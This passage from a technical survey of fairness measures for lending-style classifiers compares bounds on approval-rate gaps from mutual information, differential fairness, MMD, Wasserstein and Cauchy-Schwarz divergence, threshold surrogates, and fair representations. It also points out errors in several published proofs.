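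How a method estimates ρ affects the guarantee. Mary and colleagues penalise an upper bound on ρ, so a small penalty implies a small ρ. One of the two methods in *Fairness-Aware Neural Réyni Minimization for Continuous Features* instead trains an adversarial neural network to search for the functions f and g. A network can search only some of the possible functions, so the correlation it finds may be smaller than ρ, and a bound calculated from that correlation may be too low.

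Pearson correlation gives no such bound for scores. Suppose everyone in one group scores 0.5, while half of the other group scores 0.2 and half scores 0.8. The average score is 0.5 in both groups, so the Pearson correlation between score and group is zero. But a cut-off of 0.6 excludes everyone in the first group and only half of the second. The maximal correlation is 1, because each applicant's group can be determined from their score. A penalty on the difference between the groups' average scores would also be zero here, despite the gap in approval rates.

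### Differential fairness and the four-fifths rule

*An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* calls a model ε-differentially fair if, for every outcome and every pair of groups, the probabilities of that outcome are within a factor of e^ε of each other:

e^(−ε) ≤ P(Ŷ=y | A=a) / P(Ŷ=y | A=b) ≤ e^ε

The definition adapts differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can change the distribution of a program's output. Results from that field therefore carry over, including this bound on the gap:

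Δ ≤ (e^ε − 1) / (e^ε + 1) = tanh(ε/2)

To derive the bound, let a be the group with the higher approval rate, and let r_a = 1 − q_a be its refusal rate. The limit on approvals, q_a ≤ e^ε q_b, rearranges to r_a + e^ε q_b ≥ 1. The limit on refusals, 1 − q_b ≤ e^ε r_a, rearranges to q_b + e^ε r_a ≥ 1. Adding the two inequalities and dividing by 1 + e^ε gives r_a + q_b ≥ 2/(1 + e^ε). The gap q_a − q_b equals 1 − (r_a + q_b), so it is at most 1 − 2/(1 + e^ε).

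Group shares do not appear in the derivation. The paper illustrates this with a model that gives a positive outcome to 80% of a majority and 10% of a minority. The largest ratio between the groups' outcome rates is 8, so ε is ln 8, or about 2.08, whatever the size of the minority. The share-weighted violation that Kearns and colleagues use falls from 0.175 when the minority is half the population to 0.007 when it is 1%.

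The bound is exact when one group's approval rate equals the other's refusal rate, as with approval rates of 60% and 40%. Otherwise it is looser. For example, approval rates of 10% and 50% give an ε of 1.61 and a bound of 67 percentage points, while the actual gap is 40.

A small ε guarantees a small gap, but the gap can also be small when ε is infinite. This happens if a lender approves 1% of one group and nobody in the other, which gives a gap of 1 percentage point. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013) covers a relaxed version of the limit that avoids this problem by allowing an extra difference of δ in probability. The bound on the gap then becomes (e^ε − 1 + 2δ)/(e^ε + 1). In the lender example, setting ε = 0 and δ = 0.01 gives a bound of exactly 1 percentage point.

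The limit also has to cover every pair of groups. If a lender checks the limit only for neighbouring age bands, the ratio between bands h steps apart can reach e^(hε), and the bound on their gap rises to tanh(hε/2). With ε = 0.2, neighbouring bands can differ by at most 10 points, but bands five steps apart can differ by up to 46. *Minimax optimal differentially private synthetic data for smooth queries* (2026) uses the same argument for datasets that differ in h records.

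Ratios also matter because some anti-discrimination tests use them. The US four-fifths rule, a guideline in the Code of Federal Regulations, treats it as evidence of adverse impact if a disadvantaged group's rate of favourable outcomes is less than 80% of an advantaged group's rate. A bound on the difference between the rates does not settle this test:

| Approval rates | Gap (points) | Ratio | Four-fifths test |
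|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 50% | 10 | 0.83 | passes |
| 4% and 1% | 3 | 0.25 | fails |

For two groups of equal size, rates of 4% and 1% give a mutual information of 0.005 nats, a quarter of the auditor's value of 0.02.

A lender passes the test if the gap is at most a fifth of the higher approval rate. The higher rate is at least the overall rate q, so a gap of at most 0.2q is always enough. With an overall approval rate of 2.5%, as in the second row, 0.2q is half a percentage point. To guarantee a gap that small between groups of equal size, the mutual information would have to be at most 0.0000125 nats.

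Differential fairness gives a more direct guarantee. If ε is at most ln 1.25 (about 0.22), the lender passes the four-fifths rule and the gap in approval rates is at most about 11 percentage points. Passing the four-fifths rule does not bound ε, because the rule compares only approval rates. Approval rates of 100% and 80% pass, but the refusal rates are then 0% and 20%, so ε is infinite.

### Kernel measures

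Kernel measures avoid the problem of samples with no scores in common by treating nearby scores as similar. A kernel k(x,y) measures the similarity of two scores. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−(x−y)²/(2σ²)), where σ sets how far apart two scores can be and still count as similar. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the average similarity within each group to the average similarity between groups:

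MMD² = E k(X,X′) + E k(Y,Y′) − 2 E k(X,Y)

Here X and X′ are independent scores from one group, and Y and Y′ from the other. Group shares do not enter the formula.

For a yes-or-no decision, MMD determines the gap exactly. With a kernel that is 1 for identical decisions and 0 otherwise, MMD equals √2 Δ. For scores, a small MMD does not bound the gap in decisions based on them. Suppose the first group's scores are spread evenly over 0.00, 0.02, …, 0.98, and the second group's over 0.01, 0.03, …, 0.99. No score occurs in both groups, so the total variation distance is 1. But every score is within 0.01 of a score in the other group, so with σ = 0.1, MMD² is only about 0.0002, on a scale that runs up to 2. A rule that approves applicants whose score ends in an even digit would approve everyone in the first group and nobody in the second.

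No sensible lender would use that rule, and for ordinary cut-offs the gap in this example never exceeds 2 points. But MMD can also be small when the gap at a cut-off is large. If everyone in one group scores 0.499 and everyone in the other scores 0.501, a cut-off of 0.5 produces a gap of 100 points, yet MMD² is only 0.0004 with σ = 0.1. Reducing σ to 0.001 raises MMD² to 1.7, but estimating MMD with a kernel that narrow usually takes far more data, because few pairs of scores are close enough to count as similar.

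With a Gaussian kernel, total variation is at least MMD/√2, so if MMD is large, some decision based on the score would have a large gap. A small MMD bounds the gap only for decisions in which the probability of approval changes gradually with the score.

The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) is the squared MMD between the joint distribution of output and group and the product of their marginals. It therefore depends on group shares as well. For two groups and a yes-or-no decision, using the kernel for identical values on both variables, it is

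HSIC = ( 2π(1−π)Δ )²

This is the square of V, the share-weighted total variation penalty. For the 1% group with a gap of 40 points, HSIC is 0.00006.

*Rényi Fair Inference* objects that HSIC may be zero even when two variables are strongly dependent, and that it has no fixed scale. The first objection applies only to some kernels. With a linear kernel, HSIC compares only average scores, so it misses the group whose scores split between 0.2 and 0.8. With Gaussian kernels, HSIC is zero only under independence, but it can still be close to zero in the examples above.

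### Wasserstein distance

The Wasserstein distance between two groups' scores is the smallest average distance one group's scores must move to match the other's. For the groups scoring 0.499 and 0.501, it is 0.002. It is never smaller than the difference between the groups' average scores, and it does not depend on group shares.

The Wasserstein distance between two groups' score distributions bounds the gap in their approval rates if a lender approves applicants at random, with each applicant's score as the probability of approval. The gap is then the difference between the groups' average scores, which cannot exceed the Wasserstein distance. The distance gives no such guarantee for a lender that uses a cut-off. If everyone in one group scores just above 0.5 and everyone in the other scores just below, the distance is small, but a cut-off of 0.5 produces a gap of 100 percentage points.

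For scores between 0 and 1, the Wasserstein distance also equals the area between the groups' cumulative distribution curves, an area that Liu and colleagues list among existing fairness metrics. The vertical distance between the curves at any cut-off is the gap there, so the area is the average gap over all cut-offs. If the distance is 0.02, the gap can exceed 10 percentage points at no more than a fifth of the possible cut-offs, but the lender's cut-off may be one of them.

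### The case for Cauchy-Schwarz divergence

Liu and colleagues propose a penalty on the Cauchy-Schwarz divergence between two groups' predictions:

D_CS(P;Q) = −ln[ (Σ_x P(x)Q(x))² / ( Σ_x P(x)² Σ_x Q(x)² ) ]

For continuous scores, integrals replace the sums. If we treat the two distributions as vectors, the divergence is −2 times the logarithm of the cosine of the angle between them. It is symmetric, is zero only when the distributions are identical, and does not depend on group shares.

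Their main theoretical result is that for any two Gaussian distributions, the Cauchy-Schwarz divergence is no larger than the Kullback-Leibler divergence in either direction. They conclude that the Cauchy-Schwarz divergence gives "tighter" control over differences between groups. They describe the comparison as stylised, and their training method does not assume that predictions are Gaussian.

However, their proof uses a formula that gives only half of the divergence they define. With the full divergence, the result fails for some Gaussians. Suppose both groups' scores are Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in the first group and 0.2 in the second, and means 0.4 apart. The Cauchy-Schwarz divergence is then 3.42, while the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the first group's scores from the second's is only 2.32.

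Even where the inequality holds, it does not show that the Cauchy-Schwarz divergence is a stronger penalty than the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It means that a small Kullback-Leibler divergence guarantees a small Cauchy-Schwarz divergence, but a stronger penalty would need the reverse. The smaller of two divergences can also allow a larger gap at the same limit. When two Gaussians have the same variance, the two divergences are equal, and keeping either at or below 0.02 limits the gap to 8.0 points. The proof halves the Cauchy-Schwarz divergence, which makes it the smaller of the two, but a limit of 0.02 on the halved value allows a gap of 11.2 points.

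The inequality can also fail for yes-or-no decisions. Approval rates of 60% and 40% give a Cauchy-Schwarz divergence of 0.160 and a Kullback-Leibler divergence of 0.081.

The Cauchy-Schwarz divergence does have a valid bound for such decisions. Let s = q_a q_b + (1−q_a)(1−q_b), the probability that two random applicants, one from each group, receive the same decision. Some algebra then gives an exact identity:

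Δ = s √( e^D − 1 )

where D is the Cauchy-Schwarz divergence. The probability that the two applicants receive different decisions is at least Δ, so s is at most 1 − Δ. Substituting this gives a bound that does not require s:

Δ ≤ √(e^D − 1) / ( 1 + √(e^D − 1) )

The next table compares this bound with the one Pinsker's inequality gives for the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the first group's decisions from the second's.

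| Approval rates | True gap (points) | Kullback-Leibler | Its ceiling (points) | Cauchy-Schwarz | Its ceiling (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | 20 | 0.081 | 20.1 | 0.160 | 29.4 |
| 4% and 1% | 3 | 0.026 | 11.4 | 0.0010 | 3.1 |

Neither measure gives the stronger guarantee in every case. The Cauchy-Schwarz bound is much better when approvals are rare, but the Gaussian comparison does not show this.

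A small Cauchy-Schwarz divergence between two groups' score distributions does not guarantee a small gap in approval rates. Suppose half the applicants in each group have no credit history, and the lender gives them a score of 0.5. The other half of the first group is spread evenly over 100 scores below 0.5, and the other half of the second group over 100 scores above it. A cut-off just above 0.5 approves nobody in the first group and half of the second, a gap of 50 percentage points. The Cauchy-Schwarz divergence is only 0.02, because squaring the probabilities gives the one shared score far more weight than the 200 others. The mutual information between score and group is 0.35 nats.

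In training, Liu and colleagues estimate the divergence with a Gaussian kernel. The estimate measures the angle between the same averages whose distance MMD measures, so it has a similar weakness. They set the kernel's width to the median distance between data points. For the two groups with alternating scores, this width is about 0.29 and the estimated divergence is about 0.0004, although the total variation distance is 1.

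They also argue that a distance with a tighter generalisation bound, meaning a smaller possible difference between its values on training and test data, gives a better guarantee on new data. The Gaussian result does not support this claim either, because it compares the sizes of two divergences, not the error in estimating them.

Their practical claims are based on experiments with five datasets. They report that the penalty gives the best or nearly the best equal opportunity gaps on most of them, with competitive demographic parity gaps and accuracy, and that its trade-off between accuracy and fairness is more stable across settings than that of earlier penalties. A penalty can have these advantages in training without giving a stronger fairness guarantee at a given value of the penalty.

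### The measures compared

The table gives the bounds for two groups. The values and ceilings are for yes-or-no decisions in the example where the lender approves 10% of a group that makes up 1% of applicants and 50% of everyone else, so the true gap is 40 points. The last column shows whether, when the group shares are known, a small enough value of the measure on scores guarantees a small gap for every decision based on those scores.

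| Measure | Bound on the gap in decisions | Value in the example | Ceiling (points) | Do shares enter? | Covers every decision based on the score? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation between groups | TV (exact) | 0.40 | 40 | no | yes |
| Share-weighted total variation, V | V / (2π(1−π)) (exact) | 0.008 | 40 | yes | yes |
| Mutual information | √(I / (2π(1−π))) | 0.0036 | 43 | yes | yes |
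| Chi-squared dependence | √(q(1−q)χ² / (π(1−π))) (exact) | 0.0063 | 40 | yes | yes |
| Maximal correlation | ρ√(q(1−q) / (π(1−π))) (exact) | 0.080 | 40 | yes | yes |
| Differential fairness | tanh(ε/2) | 1.61 | 67 | no | yes |
| MMD | MMD / √2 (exact) | 0.57 | 40 | no | no |
| HSIC | √HSIC / (2π(1−π)) (exact) | 0.00006 | 40 | yes | no |
| Wasserstein distance | W (exact) | 0.40 | 40 | no | no, only random draws with the score as probability |
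| Cauchy-Schwarz divergence | √(e^D − 1) / (1 + √(e^D − 1)) | 0.49 | 44 | no | no |

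## Penalties on scores and gaps in thresholded decisions

Most dependence penalties treat each decision as a random draw, with the score R as the probability of approval. Lowy and colleagues call this assumption standard and build FERMI on it. For models that do not output probabilities, they suggest converting the outputs into probabilities first. The penalty in *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* also averages predicted probabilities, within each label class and group. These penalties use probabilities because gradient-based training needs a penalty that changes smoothly with the score, and a yes-or-no decision changes only when the score crosses the cut-off.

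Most lenders apply a cut-off, which can produce a far larger gap than random draws. Suppose two groups are the same size, and everyone in the first scores 0.51 and everyone in the second scores 0.49. Random draws approve 51% of the first group and 49% of the second, a gap of 2 percentage points, and the mutual information between decision and group is about 0.0002 nats. A cut-off of 0.5 approves everyone in the first group and nobody in the second, a gap of 100 percentage points.

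### A correction for the threshold

For a cut-off of 0.5, an extra term turns a bound on random decisions into a bound on thresholded ones. A random draw approves an applicant with probability R. If the cut-off approves the same applicant, the probability rises from R to 1, a change of 1 − R. If the cut-off refuses the applicant, the probability falls from R to 0, a change of R. Either way, the size of the change is the smaller of R and 1 − R. Let u_a be the average of this quantity in group a:

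u_a = E[ min(R, 1−R) | A=a ]

Replacing random draws with the cut-off changes group a's approval rate by at most u_a, so for two groups

Δ_threshold ≤ Δ_random + u₀ + u₁

In the example, min(R, 1−R) is 0.49 for everyone, so the bound is 0.02 + 0.49 + 0.49 = 1.00, which equals the true gap. Someone who knows only the mutual information of the random decision can replace Δ_random with √(I/(2π(1−π))). The same argument, restricted to people with Y = 1, bounds the equal opportunity gap.

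The correction is small when nearly all scores are close to 0 or 1. If 95% of the scores in each group are below 0.01 or above 0.99, u_a is at most 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.5, or about 0.035, and the correction adds at most 7 percentage points.

Many models are much less confident than this. Suppose the scores are calibrated within each group, so that, for example, 70% of the people in each group who score 0.7 have a positive label. Then u_a equals the error rate of the thresholded decisions in group a. Lei and colleagues' penalised network has an overall error rate of roughly 17% on census records. A calibrated model with a 17% error rate in each group has a correction of 34 points.

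For a cut-off other than 0.5, the average has to use 1 − R for approved applicants and R for refused ones. For example, an applicant who scores 0.6 under a cut-off of 0.8 is refused and contributes 0.6.

An example from Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2017), in *Model-based and actual independence for fairness-aware classification*, shows a large gap with less contrived scores. They define a small model with one yes-or-no feature, in which label and group are independent by construction. One group makes up 10% of people and the other 90%. If 60% of each group have a positive label, their parameters give these scores:

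- In the small group, 38% of people score 0.79 and 62% score 0.48.
- In the large group, 36% score 0.67 and 64% score 0.56.

The average score is 0.60 in both groups, so decisions drawn at random with probability equal to the score have no gap and zero mutual information with the group. With a cut-off of 0.5, 38% of the small group and all of the large one are approved, a gap of 62 percentage points. The corrected bound is 78 points. Kamishima and colleagues call independence of the random decisions "model-based independence" and independence of the thresholded decisions "actual independence".

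The correction is of limited use because anyone who has each group's scores can calculate the thresholded gap directly. In *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020) make this objection to a similar, earlier condition from Donini and colleagues, which a developer can check only after training. The correction still helps a reader who has summary figures but not the scores, or who wants to know how confident a model must be before a penalty on its probabilities does much to limit the gap in its decisions.

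### Penalising the whole distribution of scores

A stronger choice is to penalise I(R;A), the mutual information between the score itself and the group. A decision at any cut-off t is a function of the score, so the data-processing inequality and the two-group bound together give

max over t of |P(R>t | A=0) − P(R>t | A=1)| ≤ √( I(R;A) / (2π(1−π)) )

One value covers every cut-off at once, including any that the lender adopts after training, and the bound needs no correction for uncertain scores.

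The table compares the two kinds of penalty for groups of equal size. The ceiling is the corrected bound for random decisions, and all gaps are in percentage points.

| Scores in the two groups | Gap, random decisions | Mutual information, random decisions | Ceiling on the gap at 0.5 | True gap at 0.5 | I(R;A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all 0.51; all 0.49 | 2 | 0.0002 | 100 | 100 | 0.693 |
| all 0.53; all 0.51 | 2 | 0.0002 | 98 | 0 | 0.693 |
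| all 0.99; all 0.51 | 48 | 0.188 | 98 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 0.99 for 60% and 40%, 0.01 for the rest | 19.6 | 0.019 | 21.6 | 20 | 0.020 |

In the first three rows, a person's score reveals their group, so I(R;A) takes its largest possible value. In the last row, the scores are so close to 0 or 1 that it hardly matters which variable the penalty applies to.

The main difficulty with penalising I(R;A) is estimating it. A penalty on random decisions needs only each group's average score, whereas I(R;A) depends on the full distribution of a continuous score, which is harder to estimate. Sorting scores into bands makes this easier, but the penalty then bounds the gap only for cut-offs at the edges of the bands. For example, if bands are a tenth wide, a group scoring 0.51 and a group scoring 0.53 fall into the same band, but a cut-off of 0.52 can still separate them completely.

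The penalty can also be stricter than a lender with a fixed cut-off needs. In the second and third rows there is no gap at 0.5, but a penalty on I(R;A) would still push the model to remove the difference in scores, possibly making it less accurate. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how likely the cut-off is to change and whether anyone uses the scores for something else, such as setting interest rates.

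Auditing a finished model is easier than training one. The left-hand side of the bound is the largest gap at any cut-off, which an auditor can find in a sample by sorting the scores and calculating the gap at each one.

### Fair decisions from dependent scores

A pattern like the one in the table's third row also appears in real data. In *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier*, Xu compared several fair-training methods on CelebA, a dataset of about 203,000 celebrity photographs. Xu evaluated each model twice, once treating the predicted probabilities as random decisions and once applying a cut-off. For the random decisions, several methods failed to reduce I(Ŷ;A|Y) while keeping meaningful predictive value. After thresholding, the same models had much lower values and looked about as fair as the others. Xu calls this a "masking effect" because the thresholded decisions hide dependence on the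 group that remains in the scores.

The choice of cut-off probably contributed to this result. Xu chose each cut-off on the training data to maximise accuracy minus λ times the equalised odds gap, so the cut-offs were partly tuned for fairness. The decisions may be fair at the chosen cut-off, but a lender that later moved it could not rely on the result.

Xu's penalty did reduce the dependence in the probabilities, but it constrains the random decisions and not the score's full distribution. The earlier theorem, which limits what any test of a model's output can detect, applies to tests such as "does the score exceed 0.7?" only if the mutual information is calculated for the score itself. If one group scored 0.51 and the other 0.49 within each label class, Xu's measure would show almost no dependence.

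The type of decision can also change which method performs best. On census records, FairDRO had the best trade-off between utility and equalised odds for random decisions, and Xu's penalty had the best for thresholded decisions, each by a small margin.

### Surrogates for the threshold

Other methods start from the thresholded gap and replace the step at the cut-off with a function that is easier to optimise, called a surrogate or relaxation. Early methods by Zafar and colleagues and by Donini and colleagues used the simplest surrogate, the model's raw output f(x), which is positive for approval and negative for refusal. They constrained the difference between the groups' average outputs. Lohaus and colleagues showed that a model can satisfy this constraint perfectly and still be very unfair.

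One of their counterexamples concerns the intercept, the constant that a linear model adds to every output. Changing it shifts every score relative to the cut-off, which can create or remove a gap, but leaves the difference between the averages unchanged. The first two rows of the table show the same effect with probabilities, where adding 0.02 to every score reduces the gap from 100 points to zero.

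A flexible model can also satisfy the constraint without narrowing the gap, by changing a few outputs a lot. Suppose two groups have 100 people each, and every output is +1 or −1. The model approves 60 people in the first group and 40 in the second, so the average outputs are 0.2 and −0.2. Raising the output of one approved person in the second group from 1 to 41 makes the averages equal, but no decision changes and the gap in approval rates is still 20 percentage points. In an experiment on 1,000 census records, Lohaus and colleagues found that tightening the fairness limit had no effect on a flexible model's actual gap unless they also penalised complexity strongly.

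Bendekgey and Sudderth (2021), in *Scalable and Stable Surrogates for Flexible Classifiers with Fairness Constraints*, found that such surrogates can also ruin a model's predictions. They added one extreme point to a synthetic dataset, which the unpenalised model already classified correctly. With the linear surrogate and a gap of 3 points, accuracy fell from 74% to 53%. They also proved that, under certain conditions, a model can lower its training objective without limit by changing a single weight once λ passes a critical value. On census records that value was about 0.066, and the weight was on a feature marking people in protective-service jobs. Deep networks are more vulnerable because they can learn a feature that allows this. On CelebA, the linear surrogate broke down almost immediately.

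Surrogates that are never below the step avoid this failure and guarantee a limit on the gap, but the limit can be too loose to use. Wu and colleagues (2019) constrained both an upper and a lower bound on the gap. On a small example dataset, Lohaus and colleagues found that no model could satisfy both constraints when the guaranteed limit was 1.13 or less in each direction. Since no gap can exceed 1, even a limit of 1.13 rules nothing out.

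Bendekgey and Sudderth use a single upper bound, on the gap in favour of the group that an unpenalised model prefers. They write this gap as the favoured group's approval rate plus the other group's refusal rate, minus 1, and replace both steps with smooth functions that lie above them. With their sigmoid version, if m_a is the favoured group's average score and m_b the other's, the bound is

Δ ≤ 1 + 2(m_a − m_b)

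When both groups have identical scores, the true gap is zero but this ceiling is 100 points. To guarantee a gap of at most 5 points, the other group's average score must be 47.5 points higher than the favoured group's. The logarithmic version also has a ceiling of at least 100 points when the scores are identical. Both functions prevent the linear surrogate's breakdown, which is a good reason to train with them, but their values are a poor guide to the size of the gap.

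In *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2023) call the difference between the thresholded gap and its surrogate the "surrogate-fairness gap". For unbounded surrogates, they trace much of it to people whose outputs lie far from the cut-off, who made up 7.6% of the census test data and 5.1% of COMPAS. They recommend a steeper sigmoid, σ(wx), where x is the signed distance from the cut-off and w controls the steepness. If the scores of 0.51 and 0.49 come from an ordinary sigmoid, the underlying outputs are about +0.04 and −0.04. Setting w = 100 changes the scores to 0.98 and 0.02, and the penalised gap rises from 2 points to 96. However, a very steep sigmoid is almost flat away from the cut-off, which leaves little gradient for training.

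For this surrogate, their Theorem 1 as printed limits the thresholded gap to ε/2 + γ if every surrogate value is within γ of 0 or 1 and the penalised gap is at most ε. The 0.51/0.49 example contradicts this, because ε is 0.02 and γ is 0.49, so the limit is 50 points, but the true gap is 100. The correction derived above, ε + 2γ, gives exactly 100 points. The error does not undermine their advice, since a steeper sigmoid still shrinks γ. In experiments on three datasets, it produced smaller gaps than the unbounded surrogates and varied less between runs.

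*Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* (2025) proposes another close, smooth approximation of the step function and imposes it as a constraint, which avoids having to tune a penalty weight.

### Using the thresholded gap during training

Another remedy is to compute the penalty from the model's actual decisions during training. Kamishima and colleagues recalculated their mutual-information penalty from thresholded labels and reported a drastic improvement in fairness. The new penalty has no useful gradient, so they had to switch to gradient-free optimisation, which becomes impractical for models with many parameters.

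Lohaus and colleagues keep a smooth penalty but choose its weight, λ, by checking the thresholded decisions. Their method, SearchFair, uses a signed penalty, so raising λ moves the model from favouring one group towards favouring the other. They prove that the thresholded gap changes continuously with λ under certain conditions, including a strongly convex training objective. If the gap is positive at one value of λ and negative at another, it must therefore be zero somewhere between them, and a binary search finds that value. Because the search measures the thresholded gap at each step, the guarantee does not require the smooth penalty to approximate that gap accurately.

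Across six datasets, SearchFair reached gaps close to zero, and only a method that optimises a non-convex problem matched it. On the census records, however, every method that achieved demographic parity gave nearly everyone the same decision.

Bendekgey and Sudderth point out two limits. With some surrogates the gap never changes sign, so there is no zero to find, and deep networks lack the convex objective that the proof requires. Bendekgey and Sudderth instead train at increasing values of λ and stop when the measured gap is within tolerance. Yao and colleagues rescale one group's surrogate during training until the penalised gap matches the measured one. Rescaling reduced the gap for unbounded surrogates but sometimes increased it slightly for bounded ones.

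All these methods measure the gap on training data. When Bendekgey and Sudderth ran SearchFair on a set of face photographs, it found a model with zero gap on the training data, but because of sampling noise, this did not guarantee zero gap on the test data.

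## Penalising a representation to cover every later classifier

Sometimes the organisation that holds the data doesn't make the decisions. A credit bureau, for example, might turn each person's records into a set of features, Z, and release them to lenders, insurers and landlords, who each train their own classifiers. The bureau doesn't know what they will predict or which cut-offs they will use, so it can't penalise their decisions. It can instead penalise the dependence between Z and the protected attribute, to try to limit the demographic parity gap of any classifier trained on Z.

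*Learning Controllable Fair Representations* describes this setting, in which a data owner releases data to unknown vendors. In *FARE*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2022) want the limit to hold even for users who ignore fairness or try to discriminate.

Mutual information provides such a limit in two steps. If a decision depends on Z alone, perhaps with some independent randomness, the data-processing inequality gives I(Ŷ;A) ≤ I(Z;A). The earlier two-group bound then applies to every such decision:

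max over classifiers of Δ_DP ≤ √( I(Z;A) / (2π(1−π)) )

The right-hand side does not depend on the classifier. If the two groups are the same size and I(Z;A) is 0.02 nats, no lender, insurer or landlord who uses only Z can have a gap above 20 percentage points.

When I(Z;A) is exactly zero, the first step is enough. *Generating Fair Universal Representations using Adversarial Models* (Kairouz, Liao and colleagues, 2019) uses it to prove that any algorithm applied to an independent representation satisfies demographic parity. But pure noise is also independent of the group, and a bureau that wants a useful Z usually has to accept some dependence. It then needs the second step to convert the remaining information into a bound on the gap.

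### Gupta and colleagues' theorem

Gupta and colleagues, in *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation*, point out that earlier work often justified the penalty by the data-processing inequality alone. Their Theorem 2 supplies the missing step for two groups:

I(Z;A) ≥ g(π, Δ_DP)

Here g is a strictly increasing function of the gap, so an upper limit on the information implies an upper limit on the gap.

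The proof starts from the distributions of Z in the two groups, P₀ and P₁, where π is the share of the second group. The L1 distance between them is

V = Σ_z |P₁(z) − P₀(z)|

with an integral in place of the sum if Z is continuous. Gupta and colleagues first show that no classifier's gap exceeds V. They then write the mutual information as a weighted Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is the average divergence of the two distributions from their mixture P:

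I(Z;A) = (1−π) D(P₀‖P) + π D(P₁‖P)

Finally, they use a refinement of Pinsker's inequality that Toussaint published in 1975. It states that a divergence is at least f(V), where V is the L1 distance between the two distributions concerned and

f(V) = max( ln((2+V)/(2−V)) − 2V/(2+V), V²/2 + V⁴/36 + V⁶/288 )

The first group's distribution is πV away from the mixture, and the second group's is (1−π)V away. Substituting these distances, and replacing V with the gap, gives

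g(π, Δ) = (1−π) f(πΔ) + π f((1−π)Δ)

For small gaps, the V²/2 term dominates, and g is approximately π(1−π)Δ²/2.

The first step of the proof is loose by a factor of two. As with decisions based on a score, the largest gap any classifier can produce is the total variation distance, which is only V/2. Using V/2 in the proof replaces Δ with 2Δ in g, which halves the upper bound on the gap for any given amount of information.

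For two groups of equal size and 0.02 nats of information, the theorem as printed allows a gap of up to 40 points, while the corrected version allows up to 20. The printed version no longer rules out any gap once the information reaches 0.127 nats, and the corrected version reaches that point at 0.53 nats. To guarantee a gap of at most 5 points, a bureau using the printed version would have to reduce the information to 0.0003 nats, a quarter of the level that is actually sufficient.

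The theorem limits how well the best possible adversary can guess the group, although Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev (2021), in *Fair Normalizing Flows*, object that it can't because it bounds only an increasing function of the gap. That function can be inverted to bound the gap itself, as in the figures above. With equal groups and I(Z;A) at 0.02 nats, the total variation distance is at most 0.20, so even the best adversary is right at most 60% of the time. Finding the value of I(Z;A) is harder than inverting the bound.

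Gupta and colleagues illustrate the theorem with the census records, where the protected attribute is sex. They trained representations with different penalty weights and plotted the mutual information of each against the measured demographic parity gap. Every point lay above the curve for g, and the gap fell as the information fell. These results agree with the theorem but are a weak test of it. For a gap of 10 points, the minimum is 0.0011 nats on the printed curve and 0.0044 on the corrected one, so a point could fall well below the true minimum and still lie above the printed curve. The measured gaps also came from ordinary classifiers, whose gaps may be well below the largest that Z allows.

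### More than two groups

For several groups, Gupta and colleagues prove that I(Z;A) ≥ f(p_min Δ), where p_min is the smallest group's share. For small amounts of information this gives

Δ ≤ √(2I) / p_min

The earlier bound for two groups among many is at most √(I/p_min), and it also applies to representations through the data-processing inequality. It grows with 1/√p_min instead of 1/p_min, which makes a large difference for small groups. The table shows upper bounds on the gap, in percentage points, when I(Z;A) is 0.001 nats.

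| Smallest group's share | Theorem as printed | With the factor of two corrected | √(I/p_min) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 18 | 9 | 6 |
| 10% | 45 | 22 | 10 |
| 1% | none (above 100) | none (above 100) | 32 |

Correcting the L1 distance accounts for only part of the difference. The rest comes from a later step, which replaces the average of f over the groups with f of the average distance. Since f is roughly a square, this loosens the bound for small groups in the same way that averaging unsquared distances does in Hamman and Dutta's lemma.

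This matters for the kind of data Gupta and colleagues use. Their second dataset, Heritage Health, covers about 51,000 patients, and its protected attribute is age, with nine possible values. Even if all nine groups were the same size, 0.001 nats would allow a gap of 40 points under the printed bound and 9 under the other.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The bound covers only classifiers whose sole input is Z. A lender that adds an applicant's address, or anything else that indicates the group, can produce a large gap from a representation with I(Z;A) = 0. The extra input doesn't even have to be informative by itself. Suppose Z is 0 or 1 with equal probability in both groups, and a second feature W equals Z in one group and 1 − Z in the other. Neither feature alone carries any information about the group, but together they reveal it exactly. By the chain rule,

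I(Z,W;A) = I(W;A) + I(Z;A|W)

and it is this total that the bound needs. Gupta and colleagues' own training method gives the group to the label predictor along with Z, but the classifiers they evaluate afterwards receive only Z, as the theorem requires.

A limit on I(Z;A) also doesn't limit the equal opportunity gap. In the earlier example of the lender that approved 40 people in each group of 100, the true-positive rates were 67% and 100%. If Z is just that decision, I(Z;A) is zero, yet a classifier that copies Z has an equal opportunity gap of 33 points. The bureau would have to limit I(Z;A|Y=1) instead, where Y is the label for the later task. Kairouz and colleagues note that equalised odds explicitly involves the later task, so a representation can guarantee it only for a specific label. Luo and colleagues likewise assume that the later task's labels are available when they extend their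 method to equal opportunity. A bureau that wants to cover loans, insurance and tenancies would need three sets of labels.

Balunović and colleagues write that the statistical distance between the groups' representations bounds the equalised-odds gap as well as the demographic-parity gap. In the example, the overall distance is zero but the equalised-odds gap is not, so the overall distance can't bound that gap. The distances within each label class do bound it, and Jovanović and colleagues use those when they apply their method to equalised odds.

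Finally, a bound that covers every classifier can be much looser than necessary for the one a lender uses. Suppose the bureau releases each applicant's repayment band, which is independent of sex, and whether they live in a certain district, as 80% of men and 40% of women do. If there are equally many men and women, I(Z;A) is 0.086 nats and the upper bound on the gap is 42 points. This is nearly tight for the worst case, since a lender that approves only the applicants from the district, and all of them, has a gap of 40 points. But a lender that uses only the repayment band has no gap.

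Luo and colleagues tried a version of their method that used Gupta and colleagues' function to constrain mutual information. They judged it impractical because the constraint was too strict to leave the representation useful. Some of that strictness probably came from the function's extra factor of two, and some from constraining an upper bound on I(Z;A) because I(Z;A) itself was intractable. Their result is therefore stronger evidence against this way of imposing information limits than against such limits in general.

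### Adversaries from a restricted family

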